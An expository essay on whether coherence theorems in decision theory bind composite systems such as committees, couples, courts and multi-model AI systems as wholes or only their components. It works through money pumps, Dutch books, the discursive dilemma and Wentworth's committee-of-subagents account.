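# Whether coherence theorems constrain a whole AI system or only its parts

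## What the coherence theorems say and whom they are about

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences should guide choice. Together with less formal arguments, known as money-pump and Dutch book arguments, they support the claim that a chooser with inconsistent preferences or beliefs can make choices that together guarantee a loss. The theorems concern a single chooser, but many things that make choices contain several choosers, such as committees, married couples, firms, and AI systems that combine a number of models. It is still disputed whether the threat of exploitation makes such a system consistent as a whole or only in its parts, and some arguments about the dangers of AI depend on the answer.

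Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe pool their money, share a holiday booking in the mountains, and vote on every offer to exchange it. Ana likes the mountains best, then the coast, then the city. Ben's order is coast, city, mountains, and Chloe's is city, mountains, coast. Each would pay $10 to move up their own list. A travel agent charges $30 per exchange, or $10 each. The agent first offers them the city in place of the mountains, and Ben and Chloe vote yes. The agent then offers the coast in place of the city, and Ana and Ben vote yes. Finally, the agent offers the mountains in place of the coast, and Ana and Chloe vote yes. The three now have their original booking and $90 less. If each had dealt with the agent alone, Ana would have refused every exchange, and Ben and Chloe would have traded up to their favorites and stopped.

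The group here is a composite system, or whole, and the three people are its components. Each component is coherent, meaning that we can represent its choices as maximizing expected utility with one probability function and one utility function. The whole is exploitable because it accepts, one at a time, trades that together guarantee a loss.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

The same thing can happen within one person. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells a 1955 story about a new professor with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). When the salaries are close, the professor chooses by rank, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the professor prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large enough to outweigh rank. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for C,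 another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract again and has lost $60. This is a money pump, a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences.

Nobody who saw all three offers coming would go along with them. Gustafsson agrees, and counts something as a money-pump argument only if the victim knows the whole series in advance. A professor with foresight knows that taking B leads to paying for A, prefers C to A with less money, and so stops at C. But the dean can exploit even this professor by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the professor with A. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B for A free of charge, and if the professor refuses that, C for A free of charge. The professor would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and the professor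 would take B. The opening offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and A less $20. A professor who prefers A to B by more than $20 pays, even though turning down all three offers would have kept A for free.

A Dutch book exploits a person's beliefs to guarantee a loss, as a money pump exploits preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes both a statement and its negation to degree .51. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 and exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses 2 cents whatever happens. The general result, called the Dutch book theorem, is that for any set of betting prices that violates the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss.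 In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that prices which obey the axioms allow no such set of bets (with some restrictions on which bets count). Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if they are safe from this kind of guaranteed loss. Frank Ramsey, who had the idea earlier, thought the loss was only a symptom of the real problem, which was that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were presented.

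### The four axioms and the preference gap

For preferences, the usual standard of consistency comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 considered choices among lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They set four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
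- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, it remains so when the chooser faces each of them with the same probability and some third lottery Z otherwise.

Their theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, states that preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the chooser ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of *p* × *u* over its outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If the scale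 runs from 1 to 5 instead, Bangkok has 4. Both scales represent the preferences equally well. This is a problem when there are two travelers, because their preferences don't determine how many of one person's units equal one of the other's. The encyclopedia's article on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, notes that "there are no preferences spanning Alice and Bob."

Completeness is the axiom that matters most for composite systems. It requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 bills will take either, and will prefer whichever one comes with an extra cent. But someone with two job offers, one as a nurse and one as a musician, may be unable to rank them, and very likely still can't if the hospital adds $20 to the salary. If they had been indifferent, the extra $20 would have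 made them prefer the nursing job. Preferences that leave options unranked in this way are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because a utility function gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

A sweetening test reveals incompleteness only under further assumptions about rationality, and van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derived exactly which ones in *Small amendment arguments*. One school in economics identifies preference with choice. On that view preferences are automatically complete, since a person with two job offers ends up doing something. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat preference as a judgment that explains choice, and many of them think no one is required to have a judgment about every pair. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler among those who have argued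 against completeness as a requirement of rationality. The difference between the two views is easy to see in a committee, which always does something, if only by leaving things as they are, even though its members may have reached no joint judgment.

### Theorems and arguments

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a representation theorem. It shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, and it does not involve trades, exploiters or losses. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is also a representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts with uncertain results. Savage's theorem is therefore more powerful, but it also assumes a complete and transitive ranking and does not involve losses.

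*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates a representation theorem from two premises that are needed to derive advice from it and that mathematics cannot establish. The first is that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms. The second is that a person who can be represented as an expected utility maximizer really has the beliefs and utilities in that representation. This does not follow, because other representations fit the same preferences.

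Money-pump arguments are meant to establish the premise about the axioms by showing that a chooser who violates an axiom risks a loss, given further assumptions. The argument for completeness depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose the person with the two job offers now holds the nursing contract. Somebody offers the musician's contract in exchange, and then offers the nursing contract back at $20 less. Neither exchange goes against any preference, but together they leave the person $20 worse off. Nothing in the preferences compels either exchange, however, so an exploiter cannot count on the money. Gustafsson therefore builds a longer sequence in which a chooser with a gap has to pay at the first step. That argument depends, among other things, on the principle that only what still lies ahead may bear on a choice. A chooser who remembers what they have turned down, and never accepts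 anything worse than it, violates the principle and keeps the $20. Gustafsson defends the principle at length. The defense is important because the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all presuppose completeness.

Two other results mention losses and are actual theorems. De Finetti's Dutch book theorem covers betting prices, not what the bettor ought to want. The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in statistics, concerns rules that turn observations into actions. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states that, under certain compactness and continuity conditions, every admissible rule either maximizes expected utility for some assignment of prior probabilities or is a limit of rules that do. This comes closer than anything above to the slogan that whoever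 avoids needless losses must be a utility maximizer. But the theorem assumes a table with a number for how bad each action is in each state. Anyone with such a table already has a complete ranking of outcomes, whereas Ana, Ben and Chloe have three tables rather than one.

A theorem about shopping does connect money pumps with utility functions, and *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) relies on it. A record of prices and purchases contains no money pump if and only if there is a well-behaved utility function *U* such that every purchase maximizes *U* minus the amount spent. Economists use the result for single consumers, but the mathematics doesn't depend on how many people did the buying, so a household whose purchases contain no pump also has a utility function that fits them. The theorem assumes the goods involve no uncertainty, so it doesn't cover probabilities or *expected*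 utility. It also covers only purchases at market prices, not vetoes or refusals to trade.

### The single chooser

Apart from the shopping theorem, these results and arguments assume a single chooser, usually an individual person. A composite system can violate this assumption in several ways, so it helps to split the assumption into parts.

The chooser has one preference relation. Gustafsson uses this to answer the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argued from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hedden reasoned that if two rational players can end up with a result they both like less, so can the successive selves of one person, which would mean that a money pump doesn't prove irrationality. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different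 things, while a person's earlier and later selves in a money pump want the same things and ought to be able to coordinate. That is a good answer for a person, but it doesn't apply to Ana, Ben and Chloe, who want different things, so a loss to their purse doesn't show that any of them is irrational.

The theorems also assume that all gains and losses fall on a single chooser. If the two beliefs of .51 in the Dutch book belong to two people with separate wallets, the bookmaker still makes 2 cents for certain, but one bettor wins 49 cents and the other loses 51, so neither faces a sure loss. Only somebody who owns both wallets does. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) identifies the premise needed here as the Package Principle, which says that if you ought to pay one price for one bet and another price for a second, you ought to pay the sum for both together. This can fail even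 for an individual. A person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus may accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. In a group, there may be nobody who considers the two bets together.

The arguments also require a single decision rule. In the betting scenario of *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, one agent announces odds, commits to taking bets of any size at them, and faces an opponent who knows the odds but has no other information about the world. Foresight in a money pump works by predicting one's own later choices, which is easy enough if the same preferences will govern them. In the holiday case, however, a different pair of people carried each vote. The chooser must also stay the same throughout, whereas a committee can replace its members between the first trade and the last, so that the loss falls on people who agreed to none of the trades.

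Gustafsson mentions a devoted democrat who adopts as a personal preference whatever most people prefer, and so acquires cyclic preferences. By the money-pump argument, this democrat is irrational. The group that the democrat imitates has the same cycle, but none of its members has the cyclic preference, so it is unclear who could be called irrational. This matters less to somebody who wants to know how composite systems will behave than to somebody who wants to assign blame. The $90 is gone in either case, and a group that keeps losing money will eventually run out unless its members change how they decide. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes the same pattern in systems built from several language models, where no component is open to a Dutch book by itself but their joint prices can be.

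### Four meanings of "the whole is incoherent"

People who disagree about composite systems often have different failures in mind. One is a sure loss of shared money, such as the $90, which need not hurt every component. If Chloe never draws on the shared money, the three fees cost her nothing and she ends up where she started.

Another failure is an outcome that is worse for every component than another available outcome, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This can happen without an exploiter or shared money. For example, two roommates who each leave the cleaning to the other both end up living in a dirty apartment.

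A whole can also miss gains that all its components could share. Suppose that Ana and Ben have a booking in the mountains and decide by a unanimity rule, under which the whole accepts a change only if no component objects. The coast would be worth $100 more to Ben and $30 less to Ana, so Ana objects and they keep the mountain booking. Neither booking is better for both of them, but both would be better off if Ben paid Ana $50 to agree to the coast. That outcome was not among their options, so they would have to create it by bargaining.

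The weakest charge is that no single utility function fits the whole's choices, and it applies to Ana and Ben too. When they hold the mountains, they refuse the coast even with a $20 refund to split, because Ana's $10 share is less than the extra $30 the mountains are worth to her. If they had started with the coast, they would have refused the mountains, because Ben would object, but they would have accepted the refund. A utility function would have to rank the mountains at least as high as the coast with a refund, the coast with a refund above the coast alone, and the coast alone at least as high as the mountains. No function can do all three. This is the preference gap again, although Ana and Ben each have complete preferences, and it has not lost them any money. Having a utility function doesn't protect the components either. A club whose charter requires it to hold as many meetings as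 possible is maximizing something, but it makes every member miserable.

There are three views on what pressure against exploitation does to a composite system. The first is that it makes the components coherent, but the whole can stay incoherent indefinitely. The second is that the whole can protect itself from sure losses, for instance by giving every component a veto, without ever acquiring a utility function. The third is that the components will notice the unclaimed gains and bind one another by contract until the whole maximizes a single utility function.

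## The view that coherence binds each component and not the whole

The view that only components need to be coherent goes back to an example in the philosopher David Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991). A husband and wife share a bank account. He thinks the chance of rain today is 25%, and she thinks it is 50%. A bookie offers the husband a bet that wins him $1 if the day stays dry and loses him $3 if it rains. He accepts because the bet is fair at 25%. The bookie then offers the wife an even $2 bet on rain, and she accepts because it is fair at 50%.

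| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's bet | −$3 | +$1 |
| Wife's bet | +$2 | −$2 |
| Joint account | −$1 | −$1 |

Christensen called this the Double Agent Dutch Book, and concluded that neither spouse is irrational. People can reasonably disagree about the weather, and each spouse took a bet that was fair given what he or she believed. The sure loss shows that the spouses' beliefs are inconsistent with each other, because no single probability of rain would make both bets acceptable, but it doesn't show that they ought to be consistent. A Dutch book against one person's beliefs at one time exposes a defect because we expect those beliefs to be consistent, and we don't expect that of a married couple's beliefs about rain.

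On this reading, the lost dollar matters only as a symptom. In a later article, Christensen (1996) acknowledges the common complaint that no clever bookie knows our degrees of belief and can force us to bet on them. The complaint would be a good one if Dutch book arguments were warnings about bookies.

Christensen's target in 1991 was a principle about one person's beliefs over time. Bas van Fraassen had proposed it in 1984 under the name Reflection. Suppose that tomorrow you will give some statement A the probability *r*. Under Reflection, you should give A the probability *r* today, on that supposition:

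P(A today, given that I will give A probability *r* tomorrow) = *r*

Someone who violates Reflection can lose money for certain through bets placed on different days, and van Fraassen took this as a reason to accept the principle. Christensen put another person into the formula in place of the future self, and called the result Solidarity:

P(A for the husband, given that his wife gives A probability *r*) = *r*

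The betting argument supports Solidarity just as well, since a couple who violate it can also lose money for certain. Yet Solidarity is absurd, because it would require the husband to adopt whatever probability he learned that his wife had, however poor her judgment. If it also applied to her, he would have to move to 50% and she to 25% when they compared notes, and the bookie could repeat the bets with their roles reversed. Christensen inferred that something is wrong with the betting argument, and therefore with the case for Reflection.

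Ordinary forgetting is also a problem for Reflection. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, retells an example from W. J. Talbott in which you know what you ate for breakfast today but expect to be much less sure of it in a year. Reflection requires you to be less sure of it now.

### One person at two times

In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern use the example of a Mars rover to show how the bookie can exploit a change of mind. Suppose you think the rover has a 40% chance of launching and a 30% chance of landing safely. It can't land without launching, so you give it a 75% chance of landing if it launches. You sell a ticket for $30 that pays $75 if the rover launches, and you buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if it lands. Both prices match your beliefs. The rover then launches. You learn nothing else, but you now think its chance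 of landing is only 50%, so you sell a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if it lands.

If the rover lands, you collect $100 and pay out $175. If it crashes, you pay out $75. Either way, with the $50 from the last sale, you are $25 down. If it never launches, you break even, so the bookie can add a bet at the start that wins you $12 if the rover launches and costs you $8 if it doesn't. That bet is fair if the chance of launch is 40%. You now lose $13 if the rover launches and $8 if it doesn't.

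Most Bayesians, who treat rational belief as a matter of probabilities, conclude that you should have stayed at 75%. You broke Conditionalization, the rule that when you learn something is true, you should adopt the probabilities you already had on the supposition that it was true. In Christensen's terms, however, your earlier and later selves are like the husband and wife. A bookie can profit from their disagreement, but it doesn't follow that they should have agreed. This is awkward for Christensen, who accepts Conditionalization, because the betting argument is its main support, as Miller points out.

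In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden gives up Conditionalization as well. A time-slice is a person at one moment, and Hedden argues that, as far as rationality goes, two time-slices of one person are related in the same way as two different people. On this view, what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed before, and your opinions about your own past or future beliefs have no more authority than your opinions about anyone else's. Hedden supports this with a thought experiment in which a teletransporter scans a traveler in New York, destroys the body, and builds one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the traveler, but we need to know only what evidence the copies have to work out what they ought to believe.

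Hedden compares a person's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison also fits the spouses if the bookie adds 10 cents to each offer. The husband expects to gain 10 cents from his own bet, whatever his wife does, but because he puts the probability at 25%, he expects her bet to cost the account 90 cents. She puts it at 50%, so she expects to gain 10 cents from her bet and expects his to cost the account 90 cents. Each therefore has a reason to accept, even though both would prefer that neither did.

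Gustafsson replied to Hedden that the selves in a money pump, unlike the two prisoners, want the same things. But the spouses also want the same thing, more money in the account, and they get into the dilemma only because they disagree about the rain. So shared wants don't prevent the dilemma. Gustafsson also has to assume that people who want the same thing ought to coordinate, which is plausible but applies to spouses as much as to selves.

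If Hedden is right, a person is also a composite system, whose components are that person's time-slices. A money pump requires several trades in sequence, so it could never show that any one time-slice was irrational. Hedden still wants to criticize a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics during the day, and appeals to Uniqueness, the principle that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of degrees of belief. The physicist's evidence hasn't changed during the day, so at least some of those opinions didn't fit it. Someone who always follows the evidence will keep the same beliefs while the evidence stays the same, even without aiming to be consistent over time.

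Uniqueness implies that if the spouses have exactly the same evidence about the rain, at least one of them has misjudged that evidence, whether or not a bookie is around. Hedden therefore agrees with Christensen that the sure loss proves nothing, but can't accept that two people might reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many philosophers reject Uniqueness, and without it Hedden needs another explanation of what is wrong with the physicist.

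The view that coherence binds only the components also needs a criterion for what counts as one component. Hedden, in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, notes that contradictory beliefs are irrational in one agent but harmless when two agents hold one each, and that it is sometimes unclear how many agents there are. The number can be unclear even for an ordinary person. Easwaran and Stern borrow a case from the philosopher David Lewis about a man who believes that the main street runs east to west, that the railway runs north to south, and that the two are roughly parallel. He uses his beliefs about the street to get around town and his beliefs about the railway to travel to other cities, so the contradiction never causes him trouble.

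### When the couple cares about the account

Darrell Rowbottom replied in 2013 that Christensen is asking what rational belief requires, while the couple may care more about their dollar. For them, the practical loss is the whole problem. If the spouses can talk to each other and neither wants to lose money for nothing, it would be strange to call them rational while they kept making such bets. Rowbottom consults his wife before investing their savings, and trusts that other couples do the same.

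Easwaran and Stern mostly side with Rowbottom. In their view, a group has reason to be coherent when its members share a goal and can coordinate, but only in the beliefs that affect that goal. While the couple stand in the parking lot, their disagreement about rain does no harm, since couples don't usually need to plan for bookies who would exploit it. Inside the store it matters, because they are buying tonight's dinner. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a roast to eat by the fire, they will waste one of the two meals whatever the weather. They could have avoided this by talking first and agreeing to buy pasta.

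Their political examples vary the two conditions. Paul and Mitch are congressmen from the same party. Paul thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the stock market will rise in March, and he arranges for the party to gain 1 point in the polls if it rises and lose 2 if it falls. Mitch puts the chance at 1/3 and arranges for the party to lose 2 points if the market rises and gain 1 if it falls. The party loses a point either way, and they should have talked. If Mitch is replaced by Nancy, from the other party, the same loss involves no irrationality, because she may be glad of it. If he is replaced by Sheldon, a donor who shares Paul's aims, but the law forbids them to coordinate, the loss is only unfortunate.

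The spouses can share a goal without privately agreeing about the weather, but they need to use one probability, *p*, for decisions about the account. The account's betting odds are then coherent even though the spouses still disagree. On average, the husband's bet is worth 1 − 4*p* dollars and the wife's is worth 4*p* − 2, so his is worth taking only if *p* is below 25% and hers only if *p* is above 50%. No value of *p* makes both worth taking, and at 40%, for instance, the couple would turn down both. Easwaran and Stern call such probabilities "institutional credences", where a credence is a degree of belief.

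The argument can also be made without money. Statisticians often score a forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With forecasts of 25% and 50%, the spouses' scores add up to 0.8125 if it rains and 0.3125 if it doesn't. If both said 37.5%, the totals would be 0.78125 and 0.28125, which is better in both cases. Easwaran and Stern show that two people with different forecasts can always improve their total in this way, for any of the standard scoring rules. But they have a reason to do so only if they care about the total. Two rival fossil hunters who each want to be proved right, and don't mind if the other is wrong, can reasonably keep their opposing forecasts.

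This makes coherence a matter of degree, since groups share goals and information to different extents. Making one whole more coherent can also make another less so. Easwaran and Stern imagine Angela, a chemist, Lutheran and party leader, whose laboratory, church and party disagree with one another. The more she fits her beliefs to each group while she is with it, the less consistent she is over time. They don't know how she should make this trade-off. They also have no clear way to weigh their arguments against those of philosophers who defend diversity of opinion within groups as a way of finding the truth.

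### Miller's reply

Miller uses an idea from computer science to object to the line that Christensen draws between one mind and two. In the Byzantine generals problem, several generals are besieging a city and must either all attack or all retreat. They communicate only by messages, and a traitor may tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that if there are *t* traitors, the loyal generals can't be sure of reaching agreement unless there are at least 3*t* + 1 generals altogether, so guarding against one traitor takes four generals. The problem is easier if nobody can forge messages, because the generals can then compare what they have received. The traitors stand for faulty processors, which may send different values to different parts of a machine. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, and if it prevents the machine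 from reaching the agreement it needs, they call the result a Byzantine failure.

Miller treats disagreement between people as a failure of this kind. Two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals because one of them has skipped a line. They have no majority to go by and no third person whom both trust to check. The same goes for the couple with the joint account, a person who adds up the bill twice and gets two answers, and somebody whose beliefs are inconsistent at a single moment, often because of a mistake in arithmetic. Miller argues that undetected errors cause all these failures and that more checking would prevent them. If so, there is no principled reason to count an ordinary Dutch book against a person's rationality while excusing one over time or between spouses.

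The weak point is the assumption that every disagreement involves an error or a difference in evidence. Miller needs faultless agents to start from the same probabilities, and suggests that they would get these from the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favors one over another. Hedden also believes that evidence supports only one answer, but thinks it seems impossible to state such a principle without inconsistency. Miller also admits that the resulting standard is far too strict for humans.

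Miller's practical advice still holds without that assumption. Miller concludes that a couple who share an account and suspect they disagree would be irrational to bet with a bookie. An airplane with two altimeters needs a procedure for when their readings differ, even if both are within their normal margin of error. So does an AI system that combines the estimates of several models. Christensen's argument about blame gives a designer no reason to omit that procedure.

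### Three judges and one court

Courts, companies and governments act on their beliefs as bodies, and the case for coherence of the whole is stronger for them than for a couple out shopping. The standard example is the discursive dilemma, which grew out of work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant has to pay damages. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

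| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a court that follows the majority on every question holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant owes nothing. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant wins. Or it can vote only on the contract and the breach and apply the law to the results, in which case the defendant loses even though two of the three judges think the defendant should win.

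A bookie could profit from this pattern. Suppose three business partners each hold one judge's opinions with more than 90% confidence, and they decide what to buy by majority vote. The bookie offers three tickets at 90 cents each. One pays $1 if there was a contract, another pays $1 if there was a breach, and the last pays $1 unless there was both a contract and a breach. Partners A and C vote for the contract ticket, B and C for the breach ticket, and A and B for the last one. The partners spend $2.70 and get back at most $2, because at most two of the tickets can pay, so they lose at least 70 cents.

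Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered rules that turn the members' judgments on connected questions, like those before the court, into judgments of the group, and they imposed four conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of consistent individual judgments.
- The group's judgments are themselves complete and consistent.
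- The rule treats all members alike.
- The group's judgment on each question depends only on the members' judgments on that question, and in the same way for every question.

No rule meets all four. So a group that wants consistent judgments and treats its members alike must sometimes depart from its members' opinions on a particular question, as the court does when it finds the defendant liable even though two judges disagree.

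List and Pettit think that a group which acts as an agent has to accept this. An agent, in their sense, forms a picture of the world and acts on it to pursue its aims. A company that believes one thing when it signs a lease and the opposite when it hires staff will undo its own work, and its partners and customers can't rely on what it tells them. Christensen's defense of the spouses doesn't extend to a court, because the spouses can each act on their own opinion, while a court has to issue one judgment and lawyers will hold it to the reasons it gives. List and Pettit also argue that such groups are agents in their own right, because the members' attitudes don't explain the group's in any simple way. *Groups as fictional agents* disputes this, arguing that an analysis of the individual members can explain the group's attitudes. The dispute matters for whether we can call the group itself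 irrational, but it makes no difference to the partners' 70 cents.

In *Reasons and Rationality* (2015), Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit argue that coherence is a separate task for a group, whether or not it is for a person. Some philosophers think a person needn't aim at coherence, because evidence can't support both a statement and its negation, so someone who believes only what the evidence supports will never believe both. Buchak and Pettit argue that this reasoning fails for a group, which learns about the world only through its members and so has their opinions as its evidence. The court that followed its members on every question was responding to its evidence as faithfully as it could, yet it contradicted itself. A group therefore has to check its judgments against one another as well as against the evidence. Buchak and Pettit suspect that the reasoning may fail for individuals too.

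Hedden, in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, replies that they have misdescribed the group's evidence. Evidence has to be true, and a majority can be wrong. At most two of the three statements the court accepted (that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that there weren't both) can be true, and any two of them rule out the third, so the court's evidence can't support all three, whatever it consists of. Hedden leaves open what it consists of, mentioning options such as all the evidence that any member has, or only the evidence that most members have. If the court believes what its evidence supports, it will be coherent, just as a person would be.

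If Uniqueness is true, this is a good answer about what the court ought to believe. But the judges still have to reach a decision, and List and Pettit's theorem limits how they can reach one by vote. Hedden accepts this and treats the choice of a voting rule as a separate, practical question. Hedden also concedes that the approach is less plausible for preferences, since few philosophers think that reasons determine one correct set. Ana, Ben and Chloe could pool everything they know about the mountains, the coast and the city and still rank them in three different orders.

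## The view that the whole can be unexploitable without a utility function

Ana, Ben and Chloe can protect their $90 without agreeing on a joint ranking of the mountains, the coast and the city. They only have to give up majority voting and let any one of them veto an exchange. Ana ranks the city last, so when the travel agent offers it in place of the mountains, Ana vetoes the exchange, and the agent never collects a fee.

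John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) bases a general account of composite systems on this kind of veto. Competition and natural selection select against systems that lose resources by making choices that lead back to where they started, but Wentworth argues that they don't generally select against systems whose choices depend on their starting point. We should therefore expect surviving systems to behave like a committee of utility maximizers under a unanimity rule, and only sometimes like a single utility maximizer.

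### The pizza committee

In Wentworth's example, a committee of two has to agree on a pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover's utility | Mushroom lover's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a change if it lowers neither member's utility. It will trade plain cheese for any topping, and one topping for both. But it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because the utility of the member who loves the topping given up would drop from 1 to 0.

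The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function for the whole reproduces them. We could still number the pizzas so that every change the committee accepts leads to a higher number, such as cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. But this numbering puts mushroom above pepperoni, and swapping their numbers would fit equally well. If we read either ranking as the committee's own, we mistake its firm refusal to switch between the two for a preference we haven't discovered yet.

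To prove that nobody can pump the committee, let *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be its situations before and after each trade in a series, counting both the pizza and the money. The committee accepts a trade only if *u*(*s*ₖ₊₁) ≥ *u*(*s*ₖ) for each member's utility function *u*, so *u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s*₀), and no member ends up worse off than at the start. If the series had brought back the original pizza with less money, any member who cares about the money would be worse off, which is a contradiction.

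The argument assumes that at least one member cares about the money, and that the committee can always refuse and keep what it has. A reader asked Wentworth what happens if the committee has neither topping and must choose one. Wentworth answered that the preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on how the system works inside.

The same reasoning covers bets. If the husband and wife with the joint account each had a veto, each would block the other's bet because they would expect it to lose money. Suppose a group accepts a bet only if every member, using their own probabilities, expects it to at least break even, and those probabilities stay fixed. Then every member also expects the accepted bets together to at least break even, so the bets cannot guarantee a loss.

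### From choices to a committee

Wentworth also argues the converse, that any acyclic preferences (ones that never go in a circle) over a finite number of options match the behavior of some committee with vetoes.

To see why, we can draw an arrow from each option to every option that the system prefers to it. The arrows never form a circle, so we can line up the options with every arrow pointing forward. Each option's position in the line can serve as its utility for one committee member. Usually several line-ups are possible. If the system doesn't rank X and Y, some line-up puts X later and another puts Y later, because we could add an arrow between them in either direction without completing a circle. We give the committee one member for each possible line-up. All members approve of any move along the arrows, and at least one objects to any move between unranked options, so the committee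 accepts exactly the exchanges that the system accepts.

A committee of this kind can match the system only if, whenever the system accepts a chain of swaps, it also accepts the direct swap from the first item to the last. Suppose it swaps cheese for pepperoni, and pepperoni for both toppings, but refuses to swap cheese directly for both. Its swaps never form a cycle, yet no such committee matches it, because a member who accepts each step also accepts the direct swap. Wentworth rules out such cases by counting any chain of accepted swaps as a preference.

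A committee with a seat for every line-up is often larger than necessary. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the size of the smallest committee that suffices. If it is 1, the system has an ordinary utility function. For the pizzas it is 2. With more toppings, if the only rule is that adding toppings is an improvement, the order dimension equals the number of toppings. One member for each topping is clearly enough. To see that fewer won't do, compare a pizza that has only olives with one that has everything except olives. The system doesn't rank them, so some member must put the olive pizza higher. If the same member also put a ham pizza above everything except ham, that member's ranking would go in a circle:

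only olives > everything except olives > only ham > everything except ham > only olives

Each topping therefore needs its own committee member. A reader of *Why Subagents?* worried that committees could become absurdly large. A machine with 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and for some preferences among them the committee would need more members than the machine has switches. If there are infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members. Another reader replied that real preferences probably have more structure, since people care about a limited number of features of the world, but nobody in the discussion had measurements.

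### Path dependence and hidden state

The pizza committee is a simple case of path dependence, in which a system's choices depend on how it reached its present state. Wentworth gives the example of a traveler who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent if "New York" is a single option, but they are consistent if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" are different options. The traveler can't exchange one for the other, so needs no preference between them. The city the traveler came from is a hidden state, meaning that it affects the choice but an observer who looks only at the present city can't see it.

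A market also has a hidden state, the distribution of wealth among its traders. Suppose two traders have $10 each, and one buys only coffee while the other buys only tea. A cup of either costs $1, so together they buy 10 coffees and 10 teas. Now suppose they first bet $5 on a football match, each confident of winning. If the coffee drinker wins, they buy 15 coffees and 5 teas, and if the tea drinker wins, they buy 5 coffees and 15 teas. The prices and the traders' total wealth of $20 are the same in both cases.

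These purchases alone don't rule out a utility function, because a single shopper who liked coffee and tea equally could have made them. What rules it out is the exchanges that the pair would refuse once the shops have closed. If they have 15 coffees and 5 teas, they won't exchange them for 5 coffees and 16 teas, because the coffee drinker would object. If they have 5 coffees and 15 teas, they won't exchange them for 16 coffees and 5 teas. A utility function for the pair that fits both refusals, and that rises with every extra cup, would have to satisfy

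*u*(15, 5) ≥ *u*(5, 16) > *u*(5, 15) ≥ *u*(16, 5) > *u*(15, 5)

where the first number is coffees and the second is teas. This is impossible. Yet nobody can pump the pair, because each of them refuses any exchange that would leave them with less of their own drink.

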